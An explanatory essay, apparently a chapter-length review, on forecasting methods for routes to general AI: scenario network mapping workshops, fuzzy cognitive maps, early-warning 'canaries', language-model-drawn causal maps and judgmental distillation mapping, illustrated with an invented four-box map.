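Under the holonic principle, every node is a whole, a part of something larger, and a system of smaller parts. The name comes from "holon", the writer Arthur Koestler's word for something that is both a whole and a part. For example, the closure of the maternity ward is part of the decline of rural health care in the region. It also contains smaller events, such as a vote by the hospital's board, the transfer of the remaining midwives and the last birth.

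Breaking a node into its parts shows the participants more events, while the lower layers of the map show them people's reasons. A group that wanted to save the ward would have good reason to break up the node, because it might find that the board can't vote until there has been a public consultation. The group could intervene at the consultation, which the single box did not show.

The principle also makes merging less risky, because participants who keep a record of the four or five events inside each large scenario can separate them again if the details become important. Gruetzemacher and Paradice consider the principle well suited to complex, poorly understood technologies, because people may find it easier to foresee the components than the whole.

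But the principle doesn't set a stopping point, since anything can be split into smaller parts. A group can sensibly stop when further detail would no longer affect a decision. The residents who want to save the ward need to know about the consultation, but they don't need a box for booking the hall.

### What the applications show

The applications show that groups can make these maps and that participants tend to value the experience, but provide very little evidence about whether the maps anticipate events.

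Gruetzemacher and Paradice report that List recommends at least 10 people in a workshop, for diversity, and ideally 15 to 20, because larger groups take longer and become more chaotic. List also recommends that organisations invite some well-informed outsiders. A facilitator can learn from experience how many people are manageable, but finding out which group size produces the best map would require scoring maps made by groups of different sizes working on the same question.

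The service clubs are a good example of the method bringing out a disagreement about means. But List does not say in the 2007 account which of the three routes the clubs took, or whether the map changed their decision.

In another 2007 paper, List demonstrated the method on the war in Iraq, then in its fifth year. The method suited the war because participants examine who would act and why, and the war had many parties with conflicting aims. But List's advice to involve as many of the groups concerned as possible would be hard to follow there, since people who are fighting each other are unlikely to attend the same four workshops.

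Gaziulusoy, Boyle and McDowall published the most developed adaptation in a journal in 2013. They wanted to connect product development teams' decisions with the changes in society that sustainability would require. In the 2008 paper, they divide the future into three periods. The operational period covers the first ten years, which is as far ahead as most companies plan. Next comes a strategic period for the company as a whole, then a visionary period for society, which can extend 50 years or more from the present.

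They also changed what the layers contain. List's lower layers hold motives and worldviews, while the Auckland version connects changes in society, in the company and in its technology. For example, a washing machine maker might imagine a future in which households share appliances. The company would then need to lease machines instead of selling them, and its engineers would need to make them easy to repair. The team works forward from today's products and backward from the imagined society, and tries to make the two sets of events meet in the medium term.

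Gaziulusoy tested the method in field work that ended in 2010. Gaziulusoy, Boyle and McDowall report in *System Innovation for Sustainability at Product Development Level* that participants found it effective for bringing sustainability into their decisions and worthwhile for their companies. Participants also thought it could influence how businesses change. These opinions come from people who had just helped test and improve the method, and the last one in particular would need years of evidence from the companies.

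Gaziulusoy (2010), in *System innovation for sustainability*, names three problems that the field work left open. A quicker and cheaper workshop produces a shallower map. Companies normally plan for only a fraction of the time it takes to transform a society, so they may have little use for the parts of the map that lie furthest in the future. Gaziulusoy also had not yet established how widely the method could apply beyond product development.

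Gruetzemacher and Paradice describe this work more generously, saying the adaptation "has demonstrated excellent results for forecasting" networks of scenarios. That goes beyond the evidence, because the participants judged the method's usefulness to their companies, and most of the futures they imagined are still decades away. Elsewhere Gruetzemacher and Paradice call the adapted process widely used, but they cite only the 2013 paper by Gaziulusoy and colleagues for this.

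No published study appears to compare a scenario network map with what happened afterwards. In the thesis, List reviewed 15 older scenarios that other people had written for the year 2000, and found that scenario sets often turn out to have been too narrow. List's own maps were too recent to check in 2007, but they can be checked now. For example, someone could check whether the Iraq map allowed for the American withdrawal of 2011 or the capture of Mosul by Islamic State in 2014. A few successes would prove little, since some of the events on a map with 40 or 50 scenarios are likely to happen anyway. Whoever did the check would also have to count the important events that the map left out, and find out whether the events on it happened for the reasons its makers gave.

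## Running a workshop to map routes to general AI

In 2019 Gruetzemacher and Paradice adapted List's workshops to the routes to general AI. They put technologies in the boxes instead of events, and added a layer of milestones. They also shortened the schedule to two days, because only people in the same organisation can easily meet once a week for a month. The four sessions take about three, five, five and three hours. With 20 participants, the workshop takes 320 hours of expert time, or 40 working days, the same as List's version.

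The published outline is detailed enough to run a workshop from, but it leaves several decisions to the facilitator, some of which can change the map substantially.

### A map with four boxes

An invented map with four boxes can illustrate most of the steps, though a real workshop would produce dozens. Box G stands for general AI, and the other three are technologies that might lead to it.

| Box | What it stands for | How it leads to G |
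|---|---|---|
| A | AI that works reliably on tasks that take a skilled person a month | Only together with B |
| B | AI whose learning persists after deployment | Only together with A |
| C | AI that runs most AI research unaided | On its own |

The map has two routes to G. The first requires both A and B, on the reasoning that a system that can work for a month and learn on the job, as a new employee does, could do most cognitive work. The second requires only C, on the assumption that AI running AI research could build whatever was still missing.

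Either assumption could be wrong, and the map also leaves out two possible arrows to keep the routes separate. Running research unaided probably involves month-long tasks, so C may be impossible without A. A system that remembers last week's mistakes would probably do better at month-long tasks, so B may help bring about A. A real group should discuss both arrows.

### Whom to invite

Gruetzemacher and Paradice keep List's group size of 15 to 20 people. Gruetzemacher recommends choosing participants by first listing the perspectives the study needs, then finding the most knowledgeable person for each essential one. Less knowledgeable people or published sources can cover the other perspectives. Experts for this kind of work should also have broad knowledge of the field and a strong imagination.

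For the example map, the essential participants would include people who build AI agents, people who study how neural networks can learn new things without forgetting old ones, and people who use AI to do AI research. The organisers should also invite someone who thinks neither route will work, because that person is the most likely to notice a box missing from the map.

Many invited experts will decline. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, invited 32 experts to take part in a Delphi study, in which participants answer questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Fifteen accepted, and 12 completed the second round. At the same acceptance rate, organisers would need to invite 43 experts to get 20 participants. They may need to invite more, because a two-day workshop demands more of participants than a questionnaire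 does.

Employees of the leading AI companies know most about the current technology, but they may not be free to discuss it in front of competitors. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods from other safety-critical industries, suggests that software for drawing causal maps could help experts from different companies work together and might reduce their concerns about business secrets. An organiser could use such software to collect anonymous suggestions before the workshop. The suggestions would still have to leave out anything confidential, so the map might lag behind what the companies know.

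### Keeping people from promoting their own design

In 2009 the participants favoured roadmaps that suited their own systems. Gruetzemacher and Paradice rely mainly on the map's form to prevent this, since a network can include every design.

That removes one reason to argue, but participants can still promote a design by filling the map with its components. Someone who has worked on an architecture for ten years can name 15 parts of it, while a newer idea might get a single box. A reader could then mistake the extra detail for evidence that the older design is stronger.

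The outline has participants name different visions of how general AI might arrive and then divide into groups to explore them, but it does not say who should explore which vision. The facilitator could assign people to visions they don't hold. For example, a researcher who expects general AI to come from automated research would work on a different route and have to ask what its supporters think is still missing. Those supporters could correct the result afterwards.

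Having participants write down the routes they expect before they meet would also help. *scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a workshop where participants wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence, and then discussed and revised it in groups of three. That workshop produced storylines, but a mapping workshop could use the same exercise as preparation. The facilitator would know which routes to expect, and shy participants would have their ideas on paper before the confident ones started talking.

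### First session: the present

The organisers need one large room with a lot of free wall space, A3 paper, sticky notes in several colours, ribbon, and round stickers for voting. Gruetzemacher and Paradice recommend a second facilitator, particularly for the second session, when participants work in two groups at once.

The first session takes about three hours. The participants name the core technologies behind current AI research and form a group for each one. Each group lists recent milestones in its area, and everyone votes on which milestones matter most. The groups then make event trees for the chosen milestones on A3 sheets, with sticky notes in different colours for causes and outcomes. The facilitator puts the sheets on the wall and leads the participants in connecting them with ribbon.

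One group might choose the milestone "AI agents write and test software". Its causes would include large language models, training on problems with checkable answers, and tools that let a model run its own code. One outcome is that AI companies use these agents in their own research, which is a first step towards C.

Starting from several technologies avoids the trouble the 2009 workshop had in agreeing on a single starting point. But it also means the session gives most space to whatever is already successful. A neglected idea with no recent milestone gets no event tree and enters the map only if someone brings it up in the second session.

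### Second session: working forward and backward

The second session takes about five hours. After naming their visions of general AI, the participants divide into two large groups. The forward group starts from the sheets on the wall and lists technologies that current work is likely to lead to. The backward group starts from the visions and lists technologies that would probably lead to each one.

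In the example, the forward group might suggest A, because AI agents already do shorter tasks and developers are trying to extend them. The backward group might start from the vision of a system that grows into a job as an employee does, and find that it requires B. The group might also start from the vision of research that automates itself, and arrive at C.

The two groups then put their technologies on the wall and merge any duplicates. The facilitator assigns each technology to a small group, ideally three to five people, to make an event tree for it. With 30 technologies and five small groups, each group makes six trees. At 20 minutes a tree, that takes two of the workshop's five hours, so the facilitator can't let the opening discussion run long.

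### An event tree for B

The group assigned to B first has to decide what the box means. In a typical AI product of late 2026, the underlying model doesn't change as people use it. It can use whatever is in the current conversation, and many products save notes that the model can read in later conversations. For the example map, B exists when a system learns a new skill on the job and keeps it for months without its developer retraining it.

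The tree has three branches on each side.

| | Next to B | Further from B |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | Researchers can update a model without erasing its older skills | They learn to store new skills in a separate part of the network |
| **Cause** | The system can tell which of its experiences are worth learning from | Companies give AI agents long jobs and keep records of what went wrong |
| **Cause** | A separate, changing copy for each customer becomes affordable | Computing gets cheaper, or each update changes only a small part of the model |
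| **Outcome** | An assistant gets better at one particular job over several months | Companies give AI work that used to require an experienced employee |
| **Outcome** | Copies of the same model come to behave differently | Tests made before release no longer cover the systems in use, so regulators ask for repeated tests |
| **Outcome** | Customers become reluctant to change supplier, because a new assistant would have to start again | Suppliers compete to sign up customers early |

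The first cause looks like a strict prerequisite, because without it each update could erase what the system had already learned. Affordability is different, because a company could build one such system at great expense. The group therefore has to decide whether B exists as soon as one system works or only once ordinary customers can use it. If one working system is enough, affordability belongs in a separate box for widespread use.

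The second cause depends on the kind of work. An agent that writes software can often test whether it was right, but one that advises a manager may never find out, and may learn a bad habit from a customer who was pleased with poor advice. An expert who thinks this problem is hard would expect B to appear in programming years before it appears in management, which would be a good reason to divide the box.

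### Third session: joining the two sides and filling gaps

The third session also takes about five hours. The participants first review and correct their earlier work, and then the facilitator leads them in connecting the event trees with ribbon. They vote on what is most important, remove or combine the rest, and look for gaps between the paths. Small groups then make new trees to fill the gaps.

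The published outline has no step for marking whether a technology needs everything that leads to it or only one. Without such marks, the example map shows only three ribbons running into G, and a reader could count one route or three instead of two. Gruetzemacher and Paradice suggest using different colours of ribbon for complicated maps. A facilitator could use red for technologies that work only in combination with others, like A and B, and blue for those that are enough on their own, like C.

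### Condensing the map by voting

Each participant votes by placing a limited number of stickers, in one colour for high priority and another for low, on whole event trees or on the smaller notes within them. The group then goes through the trees with the facilitator and decides what to combine and what to remove. Gruetzemacher and Paradice encourage participants to suggest ideas freely during the earlier steps, because voting will remove the irrelevant ones.

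Votes measure popularity, though, and the workshop is meant to find things that most experts have overlooked. An idea that one person out of 20 considers essential may be one of them, but it will get few stickers.

Voting box by box can also remove a step that a route needs. Suppose the participants find A exciting and B dull, and B gets so few votes that the facilitator removes it. The map would then show A leading to G on its own, which nobody believed. The group should therefore vote on whole routes first and keep every necessary box on the routes that survive. Photographing the wall before removing anything would preserve the minority's ideas with very little effort.

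A well-organised minority can also dominate the vote. In the first session, participants may put several stickers on one item. Suppose 20 people have five stickers each, and eight of them belong to the same school of thought. If those eight divide all their stickers evenly among four boxes, each box gets ten. If the other 12 people spread their 60 stickers evenly over 30 other boxes, each of those gets two. The first four boxes would win easily, although most of the room did not vote for them. Limiting each person to one sticker per item would reduce this effect. It would also help if people wrote down their choices before going to the wall, where they can see how others have voted.

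### When to split a box

In the same session, the group looks for boxes to break down under the holonic principle. The outline leaves the choice to the group, but splitting a box makes sense if its parts have different causes, or if the experts disagree about the box because they are thinking of different parts.

B could meet both conditions. One expert may say that B nearly exists because current systems save notes about their users. Another may say that it is decades away because nobody knows how to keep teaching a network new skills without damaging the old ones. They probably agree about the facts, but the first is thinking of remembering information and the second of keeping skills. The group could split B into two boxes and ask which of them the route to G requires.

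B may be close if the route requires only remembered information. If the route requires lasting skills, the research on erased skills becomes one of the most important boxes on the map. The example map keeps B as one box and uses the stricter meaning, lasting skills.

A can probably stay whole for most purposes. Splitting it would add detail without separating any routes, because an agent doing month-long work needs to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes, and progress on one of these tends to depend on progress on the others.

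### Fourth session: milestones

The last session takes about three hours. The participants vote on the trees they added to fill the gaps, deal with anything that needs more attention, and agree on the final network of technologies. They then form groups by technology, propose milestones, and connect them to the relevant paths. Finally, they vote on which milestones are most relevant and plausible, and the facilitator leads them in removing the rest.

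For A, a milestone might be an AI system that builds and launches a working product over a month without a person correcting it. For B, it could be an assistant that learns in March how a company handles complaints and still handles new kinds of complaint that way in June, without saved notes. For C, it might be an AI company's release of a model that came from research in which no person chose the experiments.

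The groups should also look for milestones for intermediate technologies, because all three of these would arrive late. For example, researchers might first show that a small model can learn 50 new skills in succession without getting worse at the old ones. That would be evidence that the route through A and B was becoming more feasible, but it would provide little evidence about C.

After the workshop, someone has to copy the map from the wall into a computer. Gruetzemacher and Paradice consider a spreadsheet the easiest way, and said in 2019 that someone might have to make a proper drawing by hand. The spreadsheet should include the meaning of each box and the reason for each link, because six months later the participants may not remember why they connected two boxes.

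### What the new version leaves out

Gruetzemacher and Paradice drop List's exercises on stakeholders, goals, motives and worldviews to make time for technologies and milestones. The change suits their purpose, because people's reasons for wanting general AI are not evidence of whether a learning method will work.

But some of the boxes still depend on human decisions. A company whose AI could run most of its research might still keep people in charge, out of caution or because a regulator requires it. A map of technologies would show that C was possible, but not whether anyone would use it. B also depends on decisions, because a company may prefer to sell a model that doesn't change after testing.

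Gruetzemacher's later work on role-playing games about the future of AI (2024) covers more of this social side. Recurring themes in the games included international agreements, threats to those agreements, cybersecurity and unexpected crises. Most of these don't fit on a map that shows only technologies. A government would probably need both exercises, mapping to learn what might become possible and role-playing to think about how people might respond.

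The new version also leaves out a way of examining the experts' own beliefs, such as whether intelligence rests on a few principles or on many tricks. List's questions about worldviews could reveal such differences, and it would be worth discussing them for half an hour at the end of the second session. Each group could write, beside its route, the belief that the route depends on.

### What researchers have actually tried

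Gruetzemacher and Paradice developed the procedure with the help of one trial workshop for early-career researchers in general AI. They report that a large majority of the participants found the experience illuminating and very valuable. They do not state how many people took part or show the map the participants made, and the only map in their paper is a generic illustration. The trial is therefore evidence that participants enjoyed the workshop and felt they had learned from it, but not that they discovered anything new about the routes. Early-career researchers are also less committed to particular architectures than the senior people who disagreed in 2009, so the trial was an easy test of whether the method works among rivals.

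In the dissertation that followed, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher (2020) reports developing and demonstrating two new scenario mapping techniques, presumably this workshop and judgmental distillation mapping. They were part of a larger forecasting framework that also used interviews, a survey and a Delphi study. The dissertation drew on some of the world's leading experts in particular branches of AI, and it produced forecasts and lessons about the methods.

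The dissertation, dated July 2020, says it demonstrated the whole framework. A month later, Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that the framework had "yet to be demonstrated in practice". These statements are hard to reconcile unless the second refers to use outside research, for example by an organisation with a real decision to make.

Gruetzemacher and Paradice ended their 2019 paper by calling for a workshop with leading experts on general AI. There appears to be no public record of one, and no map from a full expert workshop seems to be publicly available. One could have been held privately, since Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that researchers shared significant work on mapping AI technology only through tools such as Google Docs.

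People still meet to draw roadmaps. *AGI Roadmapping Workshop* (2025) is the listing for an invitation-only event in San Francisco in June 2025, which 21 people attended. The event was scheduled for five hours, less than a third of the time needed for Gruetzemacher and Paradice's four sessions.

### Cheaper ways to make a first draft

The full workshop takes 40 days of expert time, and there is a risk that a poor map made by famous people would influence funding. Gruetzemacher and Paradice overlook both problems. They see little downside to trying the workshop, because the field would still have an updated map even if the experts learned nothing new. An organiser can reduce the time needed from experts by preparing a draft for them to correct.

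Gruetzemacher and Paradice propose a wiki that would work well for this. It would describe every known design for general AI, with separate pages for the components. If several designs link to the same page, readers can see that a failure in that component would affect all of them. For example, designs that otherwise have little in common might all link to a page on learning after deployment. Gruetzemacher and Paradice also suggest online Delphi studies, which in other fields have included up to 500 experts.

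Language models may produce a draft even more cheaply. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) describes a scenario workshop in which a simulated panel replaces human experts. The panel chooses the factors that matter and the possible states of each, and judges how those states influence one another. A team planning a map of general AI could use a similar panel to rehearse the sessions and find confusing instructions.

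A simulated panel would be a poor substitute for real experts. If one model plays all 20 experts, their answers all draw on the same training text, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 20 people. Simulated experts also can't report an unpublished experiment that failed last month. The organisers could still bring the simulated map to the real workshop and ask the experts which arrows they would remove.

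## Weighing the links with fuzzy cognitive maps, and finding early warning signs

A ribbon between two boxes on a workshop wall shows that the participants think one technology leads to another, but not how strong they think the link is. A fuzzy cognitive map puts a number on each link, so a computer can work out what follows when some of the technologies are developed.

### From signs to weights

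In cognitive maps like those in Axelrod's *Structure of decision* (1976), an arrow usually has a sign. A plus means that more of the first thing leads to more of the second, and a minus means that it leads to less.

When one path between two factors is positive and another is negative, the signs alone don't show which effect is larger. For example, an official might believe that strict safety rules attract investors by making people trust AI, but also put investors off by delaying new products.

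Fuzzy cognitive maps, which Bart Kosko introduced in 1986, give each link a weight between −1 and 1 and each node a value between 0 (absent) and 1 (fully present). In *The Agentic Leash*, Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2026) recall that the first published example was about peace in the Middle East. Kosko drew it after reading a 1982 newspaper column by Henry Kissinger.

The computer updates the map in steps. To find a node's new value, it takes every node with an arrow into that node, multiplies the value of each by the weight of its link, and adds up the results. It then puts the sum through a function f that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A common choice gives this rule:

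xⱼ(t + 1) = f( Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ(t) ), where f(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here xᵢ(t) is the value of node i at step t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link from node i to node j. The computer repeats the step until a pattern appears. The values may stop changing (a fixed point), repeat the same sequence forever (a limit cycle), or never repeat. The same map can end in different patterns from different starting values.

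### The four-box map with numbers

In the invented map, general AI (G) requires either both A (reliable month-long work) and B (learning that persists after deployment), or C alone (AI that runs AI research). Suppose the experts give the links to G weights of 0.4 from A, 0.4 from B and 0.7 from C. The rule then gives these values:

| Technologies present | Weighted sum | Value of G |
|---|---|---|
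| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| A, B and C | 1.5 | 0.82 |

General AI could presumably do AI research, so the experts might add a link of 0.5 from G back to C. If A and B stay at 1 and C and G start at 0, then after one step G is 0.69 and C is 0.50. After two steps they are 0.76 and 0.59, and they soon settle at about 0.77 and 0.60.

With the loop, G rises from 0.69 to 0.77, but the feedback accounts for only about 0.01 of that rise. The formula causes the rest. When nothing feeds into a node, its sum is 0, and f(0) is 0.5, so C jumps to 0.50 at the first step although nothing has caused it. That is enough to lift G to 0.76.

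The same artefact explains why G is 0.50 when none of the technologies exists. A reader could misread 0.50 as meaning that general AI is half finished or 50% likely. Subtracting 4 from every sum would lower this value to 0.02, but it would also change all the other values, and nobody has a principled reason to choose 4 over 3.

The rule also misrepresents the route through A and B. On the map, A is useless for reaching G without B, but in the table A alone raises G by 0.10, and B then adds another 0.09. Because the rule adds the weights, it counts a separate contribution from each technology, even though the route requires both.

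A mapmaker can fix this by adding a node for "A and B together" that takes the smaller of their two values, which is the usual meaning of "and" in fuzzy logic. If A is 1 and B is 0, the added node is 0. This works only if the experts have marked the junction as needing both.

The values are not probabilities either, because they depend partly on the choice of curve. A curve twice as steep is just as legitimate as the standard one, and with A and B present it would change G from 0.69 to 0.83 without any expert changing their mind. The steps also have no fixed length in time. The third step could correspond to next spring or to 2050, so estimating dates requires another method.

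Comparisons are more useful than the values themselves. A team can remove a link, run the map again and see whether the result changes much. But comparisons also depend on the weights. A and B together narrowly beat C in the table, yet C would beat them if its weight were 0.9 instead of 0.7, and few experts could say which weight was right. The team should try a range of weights and rely only on conclusions that hold across it.

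### Averaging the experts

Gruetzemacher notes that researchers can build fuzzy cognitive maps from panels, workshops or separate interviews. If they use interviews, they can weight all the experts equally or give more weight to those whose judgement they trust more.

The standard way to combine experts' maps is to average the weight of each link, counting a link as zero in any map that lacks one of its nodes. This works even when experts disagree about a link's direction. If one draws an arrow from A to B and another draws it from B to A, the averaged map contains a loop, which is allowed in a fuzzy cognitive map but not in a Bayesian network (a common kind of probability map).

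But the method also treats an expert who never thought of a link as one who judged it to have no effect. If one expert out of 20 thinks of C and gives it a weight of 0.7, the average is 0.035, and C alone raises G only from 0.50 to 0.51. An organiser who wants to keep unusual ideas should first show every expert the full list of nodes, then average only the answers of those who considered the link.

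### Canaries

Experts can also use the arrows on a map to look for early warning signs, without adding weights. Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) propose this in *Artificial Canaries*, a chapter first published as an article in 2021. The title refers to the canaries that miners took underground to warn them of bad air.

The method has three steps. First, the study's organizers ask experts what current AI lacks, and turn each gap into a milestone. Cremer and Whittlestone advise against asking machine learning researchers for the milestones to general AI, because identifying them is outside those researchers' expertise. Machine learning researchers can describe what goes wrong with the methods they use every day, and psychologists can say which human abilities machines seem to lack. The organizers might interview a few people first and then survey many more to check the list.

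Second, the experts draw arrows between the milestones. An arrow means at least that progress on one allows further progress on the other. The experts can draw separate maps and merge them in a discussion, or draw one together and vote when they can't agree.

Third, they look for two kinds of node that can serve as canaries. One has many outgoing arrows, so progress on it should unlock many other things. The other is a bottleneck that every path to some important milestone has to pass through.

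The four-box map has no canary at first, because A, B and C have one outgoing arrow each and neither route depends on the other. But if the experts decide that C is impossible without A, they add an arrow from A to C. A then has two outgoing arrows, and both routes pass through it, so A becomes the canary.

Counting arrows is not fully objective, because the count depends on how finely a group divides the milestones. If a group splits one later milestone into five, the milestone before it gains four arrows, although the technology is the same. This affects bottlenecks somewhat less, because splitting later milestones doesn't create a way around them.

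Cremer and Whittlestone would set a low threshold for calling something a canary, since they think a false alarm does less harm than a missed warning. That is sensible up to a point, but they want canaries because governments and the public have limited attention, and a list of 30 would demand too much of it.

### Two illustrations

Cremer and Whittlestone's first example is election manipulation. Researchers would begin by interviewing people who run online influence campaigns about what holds them back. These people might say that voters leave a conversation when they notice they are talking to a bot. Language researchers and experts on how children and animals learn to communicate would then map what a more convincing bot requires. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest sentiment analysis, the detection of feelings and opinions in text, as a possible canary.

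The second illustration concerns "high-level machine intelligence", which Cremer and Whittlestone define as AI that performs like an average adult on the cognitive measures that matter for economically relevant tasks. Cremer had interviewed 25 experts from several disciplines about the limits of machine learning. She and Whittlestone turned the answers into milestones and drew the connecting arrows themselves, and they call the result "far from definitive". They picked three candidate early warning signs.

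| Canary | What it was supposed to unlock | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Variable binding: separate, reusable representations of the things in an input | Grammar, mathematical reasoning, forming concepts, flexible memory | Models are very good at grammar and mathematics, but researchers disagree about how they represent things internally |
| Flexible memory: storing knowledge, recognising it and using it again | Continual learning, learning from changing data, revising old interpretations | Partial: many products save notes, but new skills seldom last without retraining |
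| Positing unobservables: using ideas that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention | Reasoning about causes | Largely present: models discuss people's intentions and hidden causes |

None of the three seems to have given a usable warning. Variable binding happens inside a network, where an observer can't easily see it. Language models were already writing grammatical text in 2020, before the article appeared, and nobody had announced that the warning sign had appeared. The ability to reason about unobservable things improved gradually alongside the abilities it was supposed to make possible.

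Flexible memory is the canary that fits the map best, since both it and continual learning are still mostly missing. *episodic memory in ai agents poses new safety risks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls memory for particular past events "conspicuously absent" from AI agents and argues that it would make them more capable and less predictable, which supports watching for flexible memory. But flexible memory and continual learning are so close in meaning that it would be surprising if one had arrived without the other.

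The result was probably poor because much of the progress came from larger training runs, which improved many abilities at once. The order of the milestones gives little warning when several arrive together. However, this tested only a quick illustration by two people, not the full method with a group of experts.

Some other proposed canaries were easier to observe. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises an article that suggested three: AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully autonomous driving, and conversation systems that can answer complex queries. The third clearly exists now. Driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities, but not everywhere a person can drive, so observers could disagree for years about whether the second has been achieved.

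More recent candidates for warning signs include numbers. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked researchers what evidence would considerably change their minds. Coding ability came up eight times, often alongside the length of task an AI system can complete, and one participant mentioned 10,000 lines of correct code. Three participants named a large gain in researchers' productivity, such as a tenfold increase.

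On the four-box map, these are warning signs for A and C. Some have partly appeared, since AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Two participants also said it would be a milestone if AI companies kept their best models for internal use. If companies do that, the public will see the other signs late.

### What the public would do with a warning

Cremer and Whittlestone want canaries to start public debate as well as guide experts. They point out that AI developers know far more about coming advances than the people those advances will affect. A canary would give citizens' juries, deliberative polls and similar exercises a specific topic to discuss while there was still time to influence the technology. They cite Taiwan's open consultations on technology policy as evidence that ordinary people can take part in complex decisions.

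This would work better for some canaries than for others. A citizens' jury could discuss bots that voters mistake for people, and recommend that the bots identify themselves. It would struggle with variable binding, which has no obvious connection to everyday life. Organisers of public exercises should therefore choose canaries that lead to an effect people can recognise.

The debate also takes time, and a jury may be unable to meet if a canary unlocks the next milestone within weeks. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge this and suggest that later maps include the likely delays. They also admit that a wrong map could direct attention to the wrong research, and that a good one could help developers move faster. They still prefer a map to each expert's private guesses, which they expect to be wrong more often. Checking that expectation would require tracking a full set of canaries for several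 years.

### Language models as mapmakers

Experts have already written down many of their beliefs about AI, so a language model could draw the links from those texts. The accuracy of such maps depends heavily on the kind of text.

Models find it fairly easy to turn short, clear passages into causal diagrams. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (Leitch, 2026) gave models 53 tests, most of which involved either this task or updating an existing diagram. The models that companies run on their own servers passed between 40 and 47. They did worst on the three tests of harder causal reasoning, where none passed more than two. On the eight tests of adding to a diagram without damaging it, scores ranged from one to eight, so the choice of model matters a lot for anyone revising a map.

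Long documents are much harder for models. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 292 academic papers with causal diagrams, which averaged 25 nodes and 37 links. The models had to rebuild each diagram from the text alone. The best scored 0.535 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision (how much of the model's diagram is valid) with recall (how much of the original diagram the model found).

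That model's links had a precision of 0.85 but a recall of only 0.31. Precision was high partly because a link also counted as valid if the text supported it, even when the authors had not drawn it. When only the authors' own links counted, precision fell to 0.35. Even when the models received a list of all the nodes, the best F1 for links was still only 0.55, so missing names were not the main problem.

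The models in this test date from late 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. But reading more carefully can't close the whole gap, because about one in eight of the authors' nodes does not appear in the text. Organisers who start with a map drawn by a language model should therefore mainly ask their experts what is missing.

Interviews gave better results in a small study by the makers of a mapping program. Causal Map (2025) reports that GPT-4 found 180 causal claims in three interviews about a farming and nutrition programme, and that human raters judged 84 percent of them correct in every respect. With a partial list of standard labels, it found 172 claims, of which 87 percent were judged correct. The study did not properly measure how many claims the model missed. The model was also told to ignore hypothetical statements, which make up most of a text about routes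 to general AI.

An arrow in such a map means only that somebody claimed a causal influence. Causal Map links each arrow to evidence from the text and does not model the system itself. This caution suits maps of general AI well, because 50 papers can repeat the same guess about memory without each adding new evidence for it.

Panda and colleagues go further and run the resulting map. Their system has a language model list the nouns in a text, keep those that can increase or decrease, and look for a causal link between every pair, with a quotation to support it. For one paragraph about AI "hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact), the model's map had five nodes and six links, while a person's had four nodes and five links. On the nodes they shared, both maps ended in the same two-step cycle.

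This result is encouraging, but it comes from one paragraph and one person, and the study gives no accuracy score. The results for a whole essay on AI by Kissinger and two co-authors were less stable. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 15 nodes and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced 20. The Gemini map ended in a four-step cycle, which Panda and colleagues read as a prediction that generative AI will grow in waves. When they averaged the two maps, the cycle had two steps and alternated between human knowledge and human understanding. The forecast is weak evidence about the future of AI because it changed when a second model read the same essay.

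*Causal Autoencoder-like Generation of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps with an LLM Agent* (Panda, Adigun and Kosko, 2025) reports another experiment, in which a model described a 180-link map of depression in words and then rebuilt the map from the description. The model recovered 178 links from a stilted text that spelled them out, but only 89 from a more readable version, though most of the strong links survived. Of those 89, 27 had become negative because the model had turned three nodes into their opposites, such as "loss of appetite" into "appetite". Experts' essays probably leave out weak links in the same way, so a map made from them will tend to show only the influences the experts thought worth mentioning.

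Language models can also supply data for setting the weights. Kafantaris (2026), in *LLM for the development of FCM*, used one to score 1,505 hotel reviews on nine topics, such as staff and noise, and on overall satisfaction. A training program then adjusted the weights so that the map would predict satisfaction from the other scores. On reviews not used in training, the map explained about 80 percent of the variation in satisfaction, compared with 67 percent for a simple linear model. Standard machine learning methods did better than the map but gave no causal diagram.

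Kafantaris also found that an early version with a much smaller language model got good test scores, but a manual check showed that the model was mislabelling the reviews. This kind of training needs hundreds of cases with known outcomes, which don't exist for general AI, so the weights on a map of the routes to general AI have to come from expert judgement.

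## Adding dates and probabilities to a map

Gruetzemacher's judgmental distillation mapping (JDM) puts dates on a technology map, which fuzzy cognitive maps can't do. People forecast only the technologies nearest to the present, and a computer works out what their forecasts imply for the technologies that depend on the nearest ones.

### From many forecasts to a small map

In Gruetzemacher's account, the forecaster starts by collecting historical data and the trends in them, forecasts based on people's judgement, and scenarios. The data can include results from "tech mining", in which software searches patents and other documents for signs of progress. The scenarios can come from interviews, an earlier round of JDM, or the workshop for mapping routes to general AI.

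Nobody could take in all of this at once, so the forecaster divides it into separate questions for each expert. An expert on chips might look at a graph of the price of computing and say whether the trend will last. An expert on neural networks might read a scenario in which AI systems learn on the job and say what researchers would have to solve first. The forecaster then combines the answers into one map, usually of six to twenty nodes.

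Experts comment on the trends because a trend that fits past data well can still predict the future badly. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found that the computing used to train landmark AI systems had been doubling every three and a half months. Ten more years at that rate would mean 34 doublings, or about 20 billion times as much computing. Gruetzemacher notes that critics thought the price of computing was falling much too slowly for anyone to pay for this. AI experts still generally expected the trend to last at least ten years, so a forecaster would have benefited from consulting economists as well.

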